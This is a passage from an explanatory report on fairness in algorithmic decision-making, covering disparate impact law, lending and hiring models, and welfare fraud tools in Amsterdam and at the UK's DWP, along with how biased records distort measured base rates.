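3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with a less unequal effect.

The four-fifths rule applies only to the first step, where it serves as a screening test. According to Mondaq, the guidelines require an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact to take a second step, a formal study of whether the procedure predicts performance. The third step addresses a harm that parity criteria miss, because it compares the employer's procedure with a better one.

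The federal government has been withdrawing from this approach since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the order directs the EEOC to remove disparate impact claims from its enforcement work, including by dismissing lawsuits. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The department said the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. In the opinion, the office also argues that regulators should presume common selection procedures to be lawful, and that the studies the guidelines require go far beyond what the Civil Rights Act demands.

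The federal personnel office acted first, dropping the Uniform Guidelines from the government's own hiring rules effective 31 July 2026, though agencies must still use job-related procedures (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). By mid-August, the EEOC had proposed rescinding the guidelines for all employers (Maurer, 2026, *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*). Experts Maurer consulted advised employers to keep checking their selection rates anyway.

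Rescinding the guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule from federal regulations but would not end disparate impact liability, as Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out. Congress wrote that liability into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and the executive branch can't repeal a statute. An applicant can therefore still sue an employer over unequal selection rates, even if the EEOC no longer brings such cases.

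## Does enforcing a fairness criterion help the group it is meant for?

A group can be harmed even as the gap between it and another group narrows. In the diabetes example, equal screening rates meant some Asian patients missed a worthwhile test. In lending, a bank that has to approve more people from a group may approve some who can't repay, and a default damages the borrower as well as the bank. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when that damage leaves the whole group worse off.

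### Loans and credit scores

In their model, a bank approves applicants in order of credit score, and people with the same score are equally likely to repay whatever their group. Borrowers who repay gain points on their credit score, borrowers who default lose points, and rejected applicants' scores stay the same. The model judges a lending policy by the average change in the group's scores:

mean change = sum over approved people of (chance of repaying × gain − chance of default × penalty) ÷ size of the group

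The outcome curve plots this mean change against the share of the group that the bank approves. It rises as long as the next person approved can expect to gain, and falls after that. Liu and colleagues say that a policy does "active harm" if the group's mean score falls, and "relative harm" if the mean score ends up lower than it would if the bank maximised profit.

Suppose repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, the values Liu and colleagues use in their tests. A borrower breaks even at a 67% chance of repaying. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank breaks even at 80%. Of Group A's 1,000 members, 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance, 200 have 50% and 400 have 20%.

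| Share of group A approved | Repayment chance of the last people approved | Mean change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
| 80% | 20% | −16.5 |
| 100% | 20% | −37.5 |

A profit-maximising bank approves only the top 20% of the group, which raises the group's mean score by 10.5 points. Approving between 20% and 44% would raise it by at least as much. Between 44% and 64% the group still gains, but by less than 10.5 points, and above 64% its mean score falls. Apart from its units, the outcome curve is the group's net benefit at a break-even repayment probability of 67%, so active harm begins when fewer than 67% of approved borrowers repay.

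Profit-seeking alone does no active harm here because the bank requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need to gain on average. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever borrowers can expect to gain from every loan that the bank expects to profit from. The condition would fail for a lender that lost only as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. Such a lender would lend to people with a 60% chance of repaying, whose scores would fall by 15 points on average.

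Now suppose 80% of group B have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 20% have a 30% chance. Without a constraint, the bank approves 80% of group B. The table shows what happens to group A if the bank has to treat the groups equally but otherwise maximises profit.

| Size of group B | Equal approval rates | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40% approved, +12.0 | 40% approved, +12.0 |
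| 4,000 | 60% approved, +4.5 | 60% approved, +4.5 |
| 9,000 | 80% approved, −16.5 | 60% approved, +4.5 |

To equalize approval rates, the bank must either lend more to group A at a loss or refuse good borrowers in group B. The larger group B is, the more it costs to refuse them, so the bank lends further down group A's list. Equal approval rates can therefore help group A, help it less than profit-seeking would have, or harm it, depending on the size of group B. Equal true positive rates avoid the active harm in the last row because they require equal approval only among people who would repay. Liu and colleagues prove that this advantage holds in some settings, but also find settings in which equal true positive rates do harm and equal approval rates don't.

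Requiring equal true positive rates can reduce lending to the group that already receives fewer loans. Suppose that 30% of group A have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance. In group B, which is the same size, half have a 90% chance and half have a 60% chance. If the bank approves only people with at least a 90% chance, it lends to 30% of group A and 50% of group B. This means it approves 89% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 60% of those in group B. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise these rates is to refuse about a third of the people in group A it would otherwise approve.

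Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and White people. They counted a debt as a default if it went unpaid for at least 90 days over the following 18 to 24 months. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, requiring equal approval rates lowered the Black group's mean score. Requiring equal true positive rates had about the same effect on that score as maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that neither constraint lowered the group's mean score. The score distribution and repayment rates come from data, but the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point penalty for defaulting are assumptions. The model also ignores what borrowers do with the money, which may be worth more to them than a change in score.

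A regulator could help group A at a lower cost to the bank by targeting the group's scores directly. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the approval rate that most improves those scores while limiting the bank's lost profit. When group B has 2,000 members, equal approval rates cost the bank 500 times its profit on one repaid loan, mostly because the bank turns away half of the good borrowers in group B. Approving 40% of group A and leaving group B alone gives group A the same 12 points for a fifth of the cost. But the regulator would need to know how loans affect scores, which a parity rule does not require.

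### When both groups lose

Critics of fairness constraints call it levelling down when a constraint closes a gap by making one or both groups worse off. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) examines when this happens if the decision-maker knows everyone's true chances and makes the fewest costly errors that the constraint allows. The constraint requires selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates to be equal across groups, either exactly or within some tolerance. When levelling down occurs depends mainly on whether the decision rule may use group membership.

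If the classifier may use a different cut-off for each group, the best way to meet the fairness constraint is to lower the cut-off for the disadvantaged group and raise it for the advantaged one. The rate that the constraint targets then rises or stays the same in the disadvantaged group, and falls or stays the same in the advantaged group. A tighter tolerance moves both rates further in those directions.

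This guarantee covers how many people the rule selects, not whether selection is good for them. When group B has 9,000 members, requiring equal approval rates raises group A's approval rate from 20% to 80%, an improvement by the theorem's measure, but lowers the group's mean credit score. Yang and colleagues also prove that precision in the disadvantaged group falls or at best stays the same. In the example, it drops from 90% to 57.5%. They warn that the extra defaults can make the group look riskier to lenders.

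"Disadvantaged" also has a narrow meaning in the theorem. It refers to the group with the lower value of whichever rate the constraint equalises. In the example where equalising true positive rates reduced group A's loans by a third, group A counts as the advantaged group because its true positive rate was higher before the constraint.

The guarantee no longer holds if the rule can't use group membership, as in American lending, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids basing credit decisions on race or sex. The rule can then only be stricter with some profiles and more lenient with others, and every profile includes people from both groups.

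| Profile | Chance of doing the job well | City applicants | Rural applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test score | 90% | 300 | 300 |
| Weak test score, with an internship | 52% | 400 | 100 |
| Weak test score, no internship | 10% | 300 | 600 |

The employer selects 70% of the city applicants and 40% of the rural ones. If it has to select equal shares without using applicants' origin, it can either reject everyone in the middle row, which adds about 20 wrong decisions, or accept everyone in the bottom row, which adds 720. It rejects the middle row, so both groups end up at 30% and rural applicants lose a quarter of their places.

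The 100 rural applicants with internships are what Yang and colleagues call masked candidates. Their profile is typical of the advantaged group, so a rule that penalises the profile penalises them too. An employer that could use people's origin would reject 300 of the 400 city interns and no rural applicants, leaving both groups at 40%.

Enforcing the criterion can also help both groups. If the interns had a 90% chance and the people in the bottom row a 48% chance, accepting everyone would equalise the rates with the fewest errors. In general, the best rule first changes its decision on the profiles where the change adds few errors relative to how much it narrows the gap. Both groups lose if these profiles are all typical of the advantaged group, and both gain if they are all typical of the disadvantaged group. If there are some of each, the disadvantaged group may lose under a loose tolerance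 and gain under a tight one, so a trial with a mild constraint may not predict the effect of a strict one.

### Eight tests of one method

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a common way of enforcing these criteria, using a tool called ThresholdOptimizer that leaves a trained model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-offs. Narla applied it to up to three models in each of eight evaluations, covering criminal justice, income, bar exams (twice), consumer loans, farm loans, health care and schooling. The table shows whether requiring equal selection rates narrowed the gap between the most and least selected groups.

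| Gap before the constraint | Models tested | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Less than 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Narla concludes that the method tends to help where the gap is large and to do harm where it is small. The evidence that it helps with large gaps is stronger than it looks in the table. Four of the five failures came from tiny groups, such as the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant among 1,235 people in the COMPAS test data. Leaving out groups of fewer than 30 people raised the successes from 9 to 13. The remaining failure was a model that had fitted its training data perfectly, so cut-offs chosen on those data did not work well for new people. With cut-offs chosen on separate data, its gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7.

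The evidence that the method harms nearly fair models is weak. One of the three failures was a change from 1.8 points to 1.9. The other two came from farm loans, where the groups were types of business.

Enforcing a fairness criterion can also narrow a gap between groups while treating everyone worse. One consumer loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. A fairness constraint made these rates almost equal, but it raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% in each of the four groups, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. If the lender refused everyone predicted to default, at least half of them would have repaid.

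Under Yang and colleagues' theorem, the constraint alone should have lowered some group's rate, because the method uses group membership. But the software also changed what the cut-offs were chosen to optimise. The original model used a standard 50% cut-off, while ThresholdOptimizer maximised the average of the true positive rate and specificity. For a calibrated score, that change alone moves the cut-off from 50% down to the base rate, here about 20%. Narla acknowledges that the study did not separate the two changes, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the constraint.

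The loss in accuracy also varied widely. On the bar exam data, three models cut the gap by 96% to 97%. Two of them lost about 15 points of accuracy, and the third lost only one.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare model from the start, and released much of what it learned. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find more invalid claims among those it did investigate. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information, such as income, assets and housing, but not sex or nationality. According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee checks whether a flagged case needs investigating, another investigates it, and a third decides the claim. An investigation is still a burden, because investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

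Amsterdam's first welfare fraud model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants very differently, according to Lighthouse Reports' 2025 investigation *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The investigation drew on the city's code and on tests the city ran for the journalists.

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
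| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Precision | 60% | 67% |

These rates imply that investigators judged 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others to be worth investigating. As with COMPAS, the group with the higher measured base rate had more false positives and higher precision. The city decided to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear an equal share of needless investigations. It thought precision measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

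The city changed the weight of past cases in the training data. Among applicants whom investigators had judged worth investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among the others, it did the opposite. Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western ones. Afterwards, the share of people wrongly flagged was almost equal in the two groups. But the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else, since the city had corrected only for nationality.

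In mid-2023, the city used the new model on all incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, and the share that found a problem was about the same as when caseworkers chose the cases. In late November, the city announced that it would shelve the model. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) attributes the decision to the biases that remained, including the one against women.

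The city's account is more favourable. According to a project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to do better than the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so there were no human decisions on the same applications for comparison. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

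The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off was suited to the training data. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Raising the cut-off could have fixed that. Lighthouse Reports found the change in direction harder to explain. The reweighting may have corrected for a difference between nationalities that was smaller or absent among the new applicants, but the totals for each group aren't enough to confirm this.

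The correction had an ambiguous result for non-Dutch applicants, the group it was meant to help. They were less likely than Dutch applicants to face a needless investigation, but the total number of investigations had gone up.

### When applicants can stay away

The examples so far take the people screened as given, but a classifier can also influence who applies. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models an employer that screens applicants with a classifier, gives those who pass the screening a costly but accurate test, such as a trial period, and hires those who pass the test. Candidates don't know whether they are qualified or will pass the screening. They know only the classifier's precision for people like them, which the employer or an auditor has published.

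A candidate who is screened out loses nothing, so only what happens after a flag matters. If the cost of the test is a fraction c of the value of the job, applying is worthwhile exactly when:

precision for the candidate's group ≥ c

In the running example, precision is 14%, 67% and 92% in the groups with base rates of 2%, 20% and 60%. If the trial costs a quarter of the job's value, nobody in the 2% group applies. If it costs 70% of that value, only the 60% group applies. The classifier has equal error rates in all three groups, but the employer never sees the capable people in the groups that don't apply.

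Horowitz and colleagues also show how accuracy and the base rate limit the outcome. Here k is (1 − c) ÷ c:

- The group stays away if accuracy is below 1 − base rate × (the larger of 1 and k).
- The group applies if accuracy is at least 1 − base rate × (the smaller of 1 and k).

When the trial costs half the job's value, k is 1 and the two limits coincide, so a group applies only if the classifier is at least as accurate for it as one that flags nobody. At other costs, there is a range of accuracy in which the group may or may not apply. Suppose the trial costs a quarter of the job's value and 200 of a group's 1,000 members are qualified. A classifier that flags all 200 and 250 unqualified people is 75% accurate and has a precision of 44%, so the group applies. One that flags 10 qualified and 60 unqualified people is also 75% accurate, but its precision is 14%, so the group does not apply.

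An employer that tunes its classifier for accuracy on the people who apply can therefore end up determining which groups apply. Horowitz and colleagues propose a restriction, related to the fairness criteria, under which groups apply in order of their base rates whichever classifier is used. A government could then get a group with a low base rate to apply by subsidising its members' trials. The paper's experiments used real data but simulated the candidates' choices, and real applicants may not know how precise a classifier is for their group, or may not act on it.

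Self-selection can also undo the benefit of a fairness constraint. The constraints that Yang and colleagues study lower precision in the disadvantaged group when the rule uses group membership. If the next step is burdensome, a constraint that makes the screening easier to pass may give applicants less reason to apply.

### When base rates react to the rule

The way a court or agency decides whom to punish can also change how many people break the rules. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, model a court that sees imperfect evidence about each person and announces in advance how strong the evidence must be for a conviction. People commit a crime if it pays, taking into account that a court may also convict the innocent. A person is deterred when:

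true positive rate − false positive rate > (gain from crime − gain from staying honest) ÷ penalty

The left side is how much committing the crime raises the chance of conviction. The right side can differ between groups, for instance because one has fewer legal jobs open to it, and their crime rates then differ too. But whatever a group's circumstances, the court reduces its crime rate most by making the left side as large as possible. If the evidence is equally informative in every group, the same cut-off on the evidence does this for all of them. Minimising crime then produces equal error rates, even though the court has no preference for fairness.

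Suppose the evidence is distributed like the blood readings in the earlier example, averaging 0 for innocent people and 2 for guilty ones. The table compares the best cut-off for deterrence with a rule that convicts anyone at least 50% likely to be guilty, before anyone's behaviour changes.

| | Cut-off of 1 on the evidence, any group | 50% risk, group with a 20% crime rate | 50% risk, group with a 2% crime rate |
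|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 84% | 62% | 17% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Difference | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

A cut-off on the evidence deters someone who would gain $6,000 more from crime than from honest work and faces a $10,000 penalty, but a cut-off on risk does not. A risk estimate includes the group's crime rate, which no individual controls. Counting that rate for or against people weakens the link between what they do and what happens to them.

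This reverses the earlier result that one cut-off on risk serves every group best, but only under demanding conditions. People must know the rule and respond to it, and the court must stick to it. The court must also aim only to reduce crime, giving no weight to the suffering of people it wrongly convicts. In the group with a 2% crime rate, the best cut-off for deterrence convicts about 17 guilty and 156 innocent people per 1,000. Few people would accept that as fair to the group, although the error rates are equal.

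For equal error rates to be best, the evidence must also be equally informative about every group. If it were perfect for one group and noisy for another, the best rule would make no mistakes in the first group and some in the second, so equalizing error rates would require deliberate mistakes in the first. Jung and colleagues show that equal error rates can fail to be best even when the court can deter both groups equally well, if the evidence has a differently shaped distribution in each.

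The result still holds if police decide whom to investigate, provided the court equalises error rates among the people investigated. But the police in this version of the model try to maximise successful investigations, so they shift effort towards whichever group has the higher crime rate until the groups' rates are equal. Depending on how crime responds to deterrence, that division of police effort can produce either the least or the most crime possible under the court's rule.

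## How far can measured base rates be trusted?

The base rates in the previous sections are shares of people who have a condition, but a hospital or agency can only count the people its records list as having it. Those records may track arrests instead of crimes, or medical bills instead of illnesses. They may cover only the people someone checked, or include a larger share of one group's cases than of another's. Two groups with the same true base rate can then appear to have very different rates, and a real difference can disappear.

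### Unequal recording

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 20% of each group has an illness. Doctors have diagnosed 80% of the cases in group A but only 40% in group B, whose members see a doctor less often. The records therefore contain 160 cases in group A and 80 in group B, so the recorded base rates are 16% and 8%. The other 40 ill people in group A and 120 in group B count as healthy.

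Now suppose a hospital uses the running example's classifier on both groups and checks its performance against these records.

| | True figures, both groups | Group A's records | Group B's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 16% | 8% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 13% | 19% |
| Precision | 67% | 53% | 27% |
| False omission rate | 5% | 4% | 2% |

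The classifier works equally well in both groups, but the hospital would conclude that it raises more false alarms in group B. If the break-even risk were 30%, the recorded precision of 27% would make the classifier appear to harm group B, although its true precision is 67%. The recorded true positive rate is correct only because the recorded cases are typical of all cases. If doctors had diagnosed mainly the obvious cases, which a classifier also finds most easily, the recorded true positive rate would be too high.

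A risk score trained on these records predicts a person's chance of being both ill and diagnosed. A score of 20% therefore corresponds to a true risk of 25% in group A and 50% in group B. If the hospital treats everyone who scores at least 20%, a member of group B with a true risk of 40% scores 16% and is not treated, while a member of group A with a true risk of 30% scores 24% and is. A calibration check would not reveal the error, because it would use the same records. If the score predicted benefit fraud instead, the same cut-off would make investigators too lenient towards group B.

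When the records contain no false cases, dividing the recorded base rate by the share of cases detected gives the true one. If some people without the condition also have a record of it, the formula becomes:

true base rate = (recorded rate − false record rate) ÷ (detection rate − false record rate)

False records matter most when the condition is rare. If doctors detect 80% of cases and 1% of healthy people have a false record, a group in which 2% of people have a record of the condition has a true base rate of 1.3%, and about half of its records are wrong.

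The detection rate has to come from outside the records, usually from testing a random sample. The American diabetes studies could count undiagnosed cases because the survey they used included blood tests, but the English study of BMI and ethnicity relied on medical records. If doctors had diagnosed a smaller share of one group's diabetes, that group's equivalent BMI would have come out too high. Arrest records have the same weakness. If police caught Black reoffenders just 1.3 times as often as White ones, that would be enough to produce the whole gap in the COMPAS base rates.

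### Outcomes known only for people who were checked

Suppose two groups each file 1,000 benefit claims, 10% of each group's claims are false, and a check always reveals a false claim. An agency randomly checks 200 claims from group A and 50 from group B, and finds 20 false claims in group A and 5 in group B. If it treats unchecked claims as honest, it will record fraud rates of 2% and 0.5%, and group A will appear to commit fraud four times as often as group B.

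Suppose the agency then divides next year's 250 checks in proportion to the false claims it found. It again checks 200 claims from group A and 50 from group B, and finds 20 and 5 false claims. More years of data collected this way never correct the mistake. If the agency instead sent every check to the group with more recorded fraud, it would find 25 false claims in group A and none in group B.

The share of checks that find a false claim is 10% in both groups, which matches the true rate only because the agency chose claims at random. Caseworkers usually check claims that look suspicious, so the claims they check have a higher rate of fraud than the rest. This may be why Amsterdam's Smart Check, which learned from such cases, flagged too many people. Lenders have a similar problem, since a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

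Checking a random sample avoids this, but it bothers some people whom nobody suspects. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates fraud and error this way. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), it samples five or six benefits each year and reuses earlier rates for the others. For a benefit it has never sampled, it typically uses the rate of a similar one. In 2025–26, sampling covered 91% of spending.

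Even a base rate measured from a random sample depends on what reviewers count as fraud. DWP's definition requires a suspicion of fraudulent intent, so reviewers have to judge a person's motives. The head of the National Audit Office disagrees with some of DWP's other classifications. For example, DWP sometimes blames claimants for not declaring income from another benefit, even though its own records contain that income.

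DWP's figures are also shares of money, not of people, and they depend on which benefits are included. In 2025–26, fraud was 6.8% of spending on Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, and 4.2% of spending on all benefits except the State Pension. With the State Pension included, it was 2.2%, the figure a minister gave in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

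### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

A famous case of a misleading stand-in comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, *Science*, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to pick patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The study compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large teaching hospital with their later costs and illnesses. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme.

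The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and it did so about equally well for both groups, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients therefore had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the algorithm as competent at predicting the wrong thing.

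Black people made up 12% of the patients and 17.7% of those selected, so comparing selection rates would have suggested that the algorithm favoured them. To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing selected White patients with sicker Black patients who had missed out, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of places to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it comes from the simulated swaps. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted cost and 27% if it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The 46.5% figure is therefore a better measure of the disparity than of what a new model would achieve. The swaps also relied on diagnosed illnesses, so if doctors had missed more illness in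 Black patients, the true disparity would have been larger.

### Chest X-rays

Researchers usually take the correct diagnosis for a medical image from a doctor's report. For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on 707,626 images from three American collections. Software had extracted most of the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. The researchers measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a recorded disease whom a model labelled as having "no finding". In the one collection that included race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups.

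The models also raised fewer false alarms in these groups, so they were not simply less accurate for them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models wrongly clear these patients more readily. But a common cut-off on a calibrated score also produces more missed cases and fewer false alarms in a group with a lower base rate. Patients under 20 were ill far less often, and those the models cleared were less likely to be ill than the older patients they cleared. The young patients' higher underdiagnosis rate is therefore weak evidence that the models treated them wrongly.

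Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that the radiologists' reports may contain the same bias as the models. If radiologists overlooked disease in Black patients, the records would list those patients as healthy, and a model that also called them healthy would count as correct. The measured gap would then be smaller than the real one. In a 2022 reply in the same journal, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected that the study could not separate a biased model from biased data, because its test images had the same flaws as its training images.

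Later evidence suggests that the cut-off is an important part of the problem. The 2026 comparison of 117 chest X-ray classifiers traced racial gaps in false positive rates to the shared cut-off rather than to worse ranking of any group's images. But it also checked the models against recorded diagnoses, so it can't show whether doctors recorded disease equally well in every group.

### Equalised base rates in hiring data

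Unequal base rates cause many conflicts between fairness criteria, so a developer may want to equalise them in the training data. Suppose a group of 1,000 younger applicants and a group of 1,000 older applicants each contain 200 strong, 300 average and 500 weak candidates. Employers call back every strong or average younger applicant but only the strong older ones, so the callback rate is 50% for younger applicants and 20% for older ones.

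The developer gives each older applicant who got a callback a weight of four, which makes 800 weighted callbacks and 800 rejections. In the weighted data, a model that knows applicants' ages and reproduces these decisions perfectly selects half of each group and makes no errors, so it satisfies selection-rate parity, error-rate parity and predictive parity. Among the real applicants, it still selects 500 younger people and 200 older ones, and it rejects every average older applicant.

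Sariola and colleagues (2026) found this problem in data on age discrimination in hiring. The data came from a large audit study, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that match except for one characteristic. Because the applicants are equally qualified, any difference in callbacks is due to that characteristic. According to Narla's summary, resampling the data to equalise base rates seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but the audit data showed a remaining disparity of about 10%. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI tools that screen CVs, reports that Sariola and colleagues called this an "illusion of fairness" and that the measured discrimination changed direction in some conditions.

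Audit studies don't need a reliable record of who was suitable, because the researchers set each applicant's qualifications. They can reveal unequal treatment, but they can't measure a group's true base rate because they can't show how well the applicants would have done the job.

### Universal Credit advances

People making a new Universal Credit claim can ask for an advance to cover the wait for their first payment. A DWP model scores these requests for fraud risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record of the tool, describes it as a supervised classifier, meaning it was trained on past requests with recorded outcomes. An official reviews each flagged request without knowing that the model chose it, and approves or refuses the advance.

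DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025. It counts a flag as correct if the official refused the advance. Refusal stands in for fraud, but an official might also refuse an honest claimant who couldn't produce the right documents. The table gives each group's results as a multiple of the comparison group's.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of being flagged | Precision |
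|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Not UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP treats it as a good sign when a group's relative flag rate and relative precision are both above 1 or both below 1. By this test, the model did well for people under 35, couples and people who reported an illness. It did badly for people over 45, whom it flagged more often but with lower precision, and DWP decided to retrain it. The department still had "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept the model in use.

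The test is poor, as the figures for couples show. The model flagged couples almost as often as single people, but flags on couples were only a quarter as likely to be correct. If the score were calibrated, precision would be above the cut-off in every group, so single people's precision would have to be at least four times the cut-off to produce a gap this large. A simpler explanation is that the model overstates the risk of couples' requests.

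DWP published only ratios, so nobody outside the department can compare a group's precision with the break-even risk, though a rough upper limit on precision can be estimated. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, or at most 7.5% of the £800 million paid. Officials found fraud 2.9 times as often among flagged requests as in a random control sample. If the share of fraudulent requests was similar to the share of money, overall precision was at most about 22%, and precision for couples would have been about 5%.

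Low precision doesn't prove that the model does more harm than good. When officials approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day, so the break-even risk may be low. A wrongful refusal would do much more harm, but the assessment doesn't estimate how often that happens. DWP could also estimate each group's false omission rate from the control sample, which includes requests that the model considered low-risk, but the assessment doesn't report it.

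The benefits are also modest. In a December 2025 letter to MPs, DWP's most senior official wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by finding about 7,000 requests that officials then refused (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). He acknowledged that DWP has no formal random checks to measure exactly what proportion of requests are fraudulent, so it infers the level of fraud from wider statistics.

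The figures for nationality are the hardest to interpret. The model flagged people from other countries more than twice as often as UK nationals, with almost the same precision. A calibrated score would produce this pattern if fraud were more common among requests from people from other countries. But the same pattern would appear if the model flagged too many of them and officials refused too many of their honest requests. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry after seeing evidence that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). That evidence doesn't rule out bias, because other inputs can vary with nationality and the officials' decisions may also be biased.

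Even a person's group may be recorded wrongly. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request in the name of a 20-year-old may come from someone much older. An honest 20-year-old whose request looks similar is then more likely to face a review because other people lied about their age.

DWP also lacks data on most of the characteristics that equality law protects. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have answered the relevant question. Too few of the flagged claimants had, so age was the only protected characteristic in the 2025 assessment. An internal analysis from February 2024 treated more characteristics as protected and, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The 2025 assessment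 includes illness and couple status but warns against using them as proxies for disability and marriage. It does not cover ethnicity.

DWP published its analysis after outside pressure. The legal charity Public Law Project obtained the 2024 document under freedom of information law and gave evidence to the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the committee found DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and that the department then promised to publish its analysis of bias. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP's internal analyses also found disparities in several pilot tools.

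DWP is now testing a model for claims already in payment. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the model would help choose claims for review and that staff would make all the decisions. In October, an MP had asked for the number of claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and for the referral and outcome rates for each protected characteristic. The UK Parliament answer gave no rates, but stated that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation.

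If staff review only the claims that the new model selects, DWP will learn nothing about errors in the claims the model does not select. The department already samples Universal Credit claims to estimate fraud and error. It could score the same claims with the model to estimate how many errors the model misses in each group.

### Small groups

Even perfect records leave uncertainty when a group is small. In a study of 1,000 people from the running example's 2% group, 16 of the 114 flagged people would have the condition, and the 95% confidence interval for precision would run from about 9% to 22%. If the break-even risk is 20%, a study of this size can't rule out that the classifier helps the group. The false omission rate is much less of a problem because its interval, based on 4 missed cases among 886 unflagged people, runs from 0.2% to 1.2%, far below 20%.

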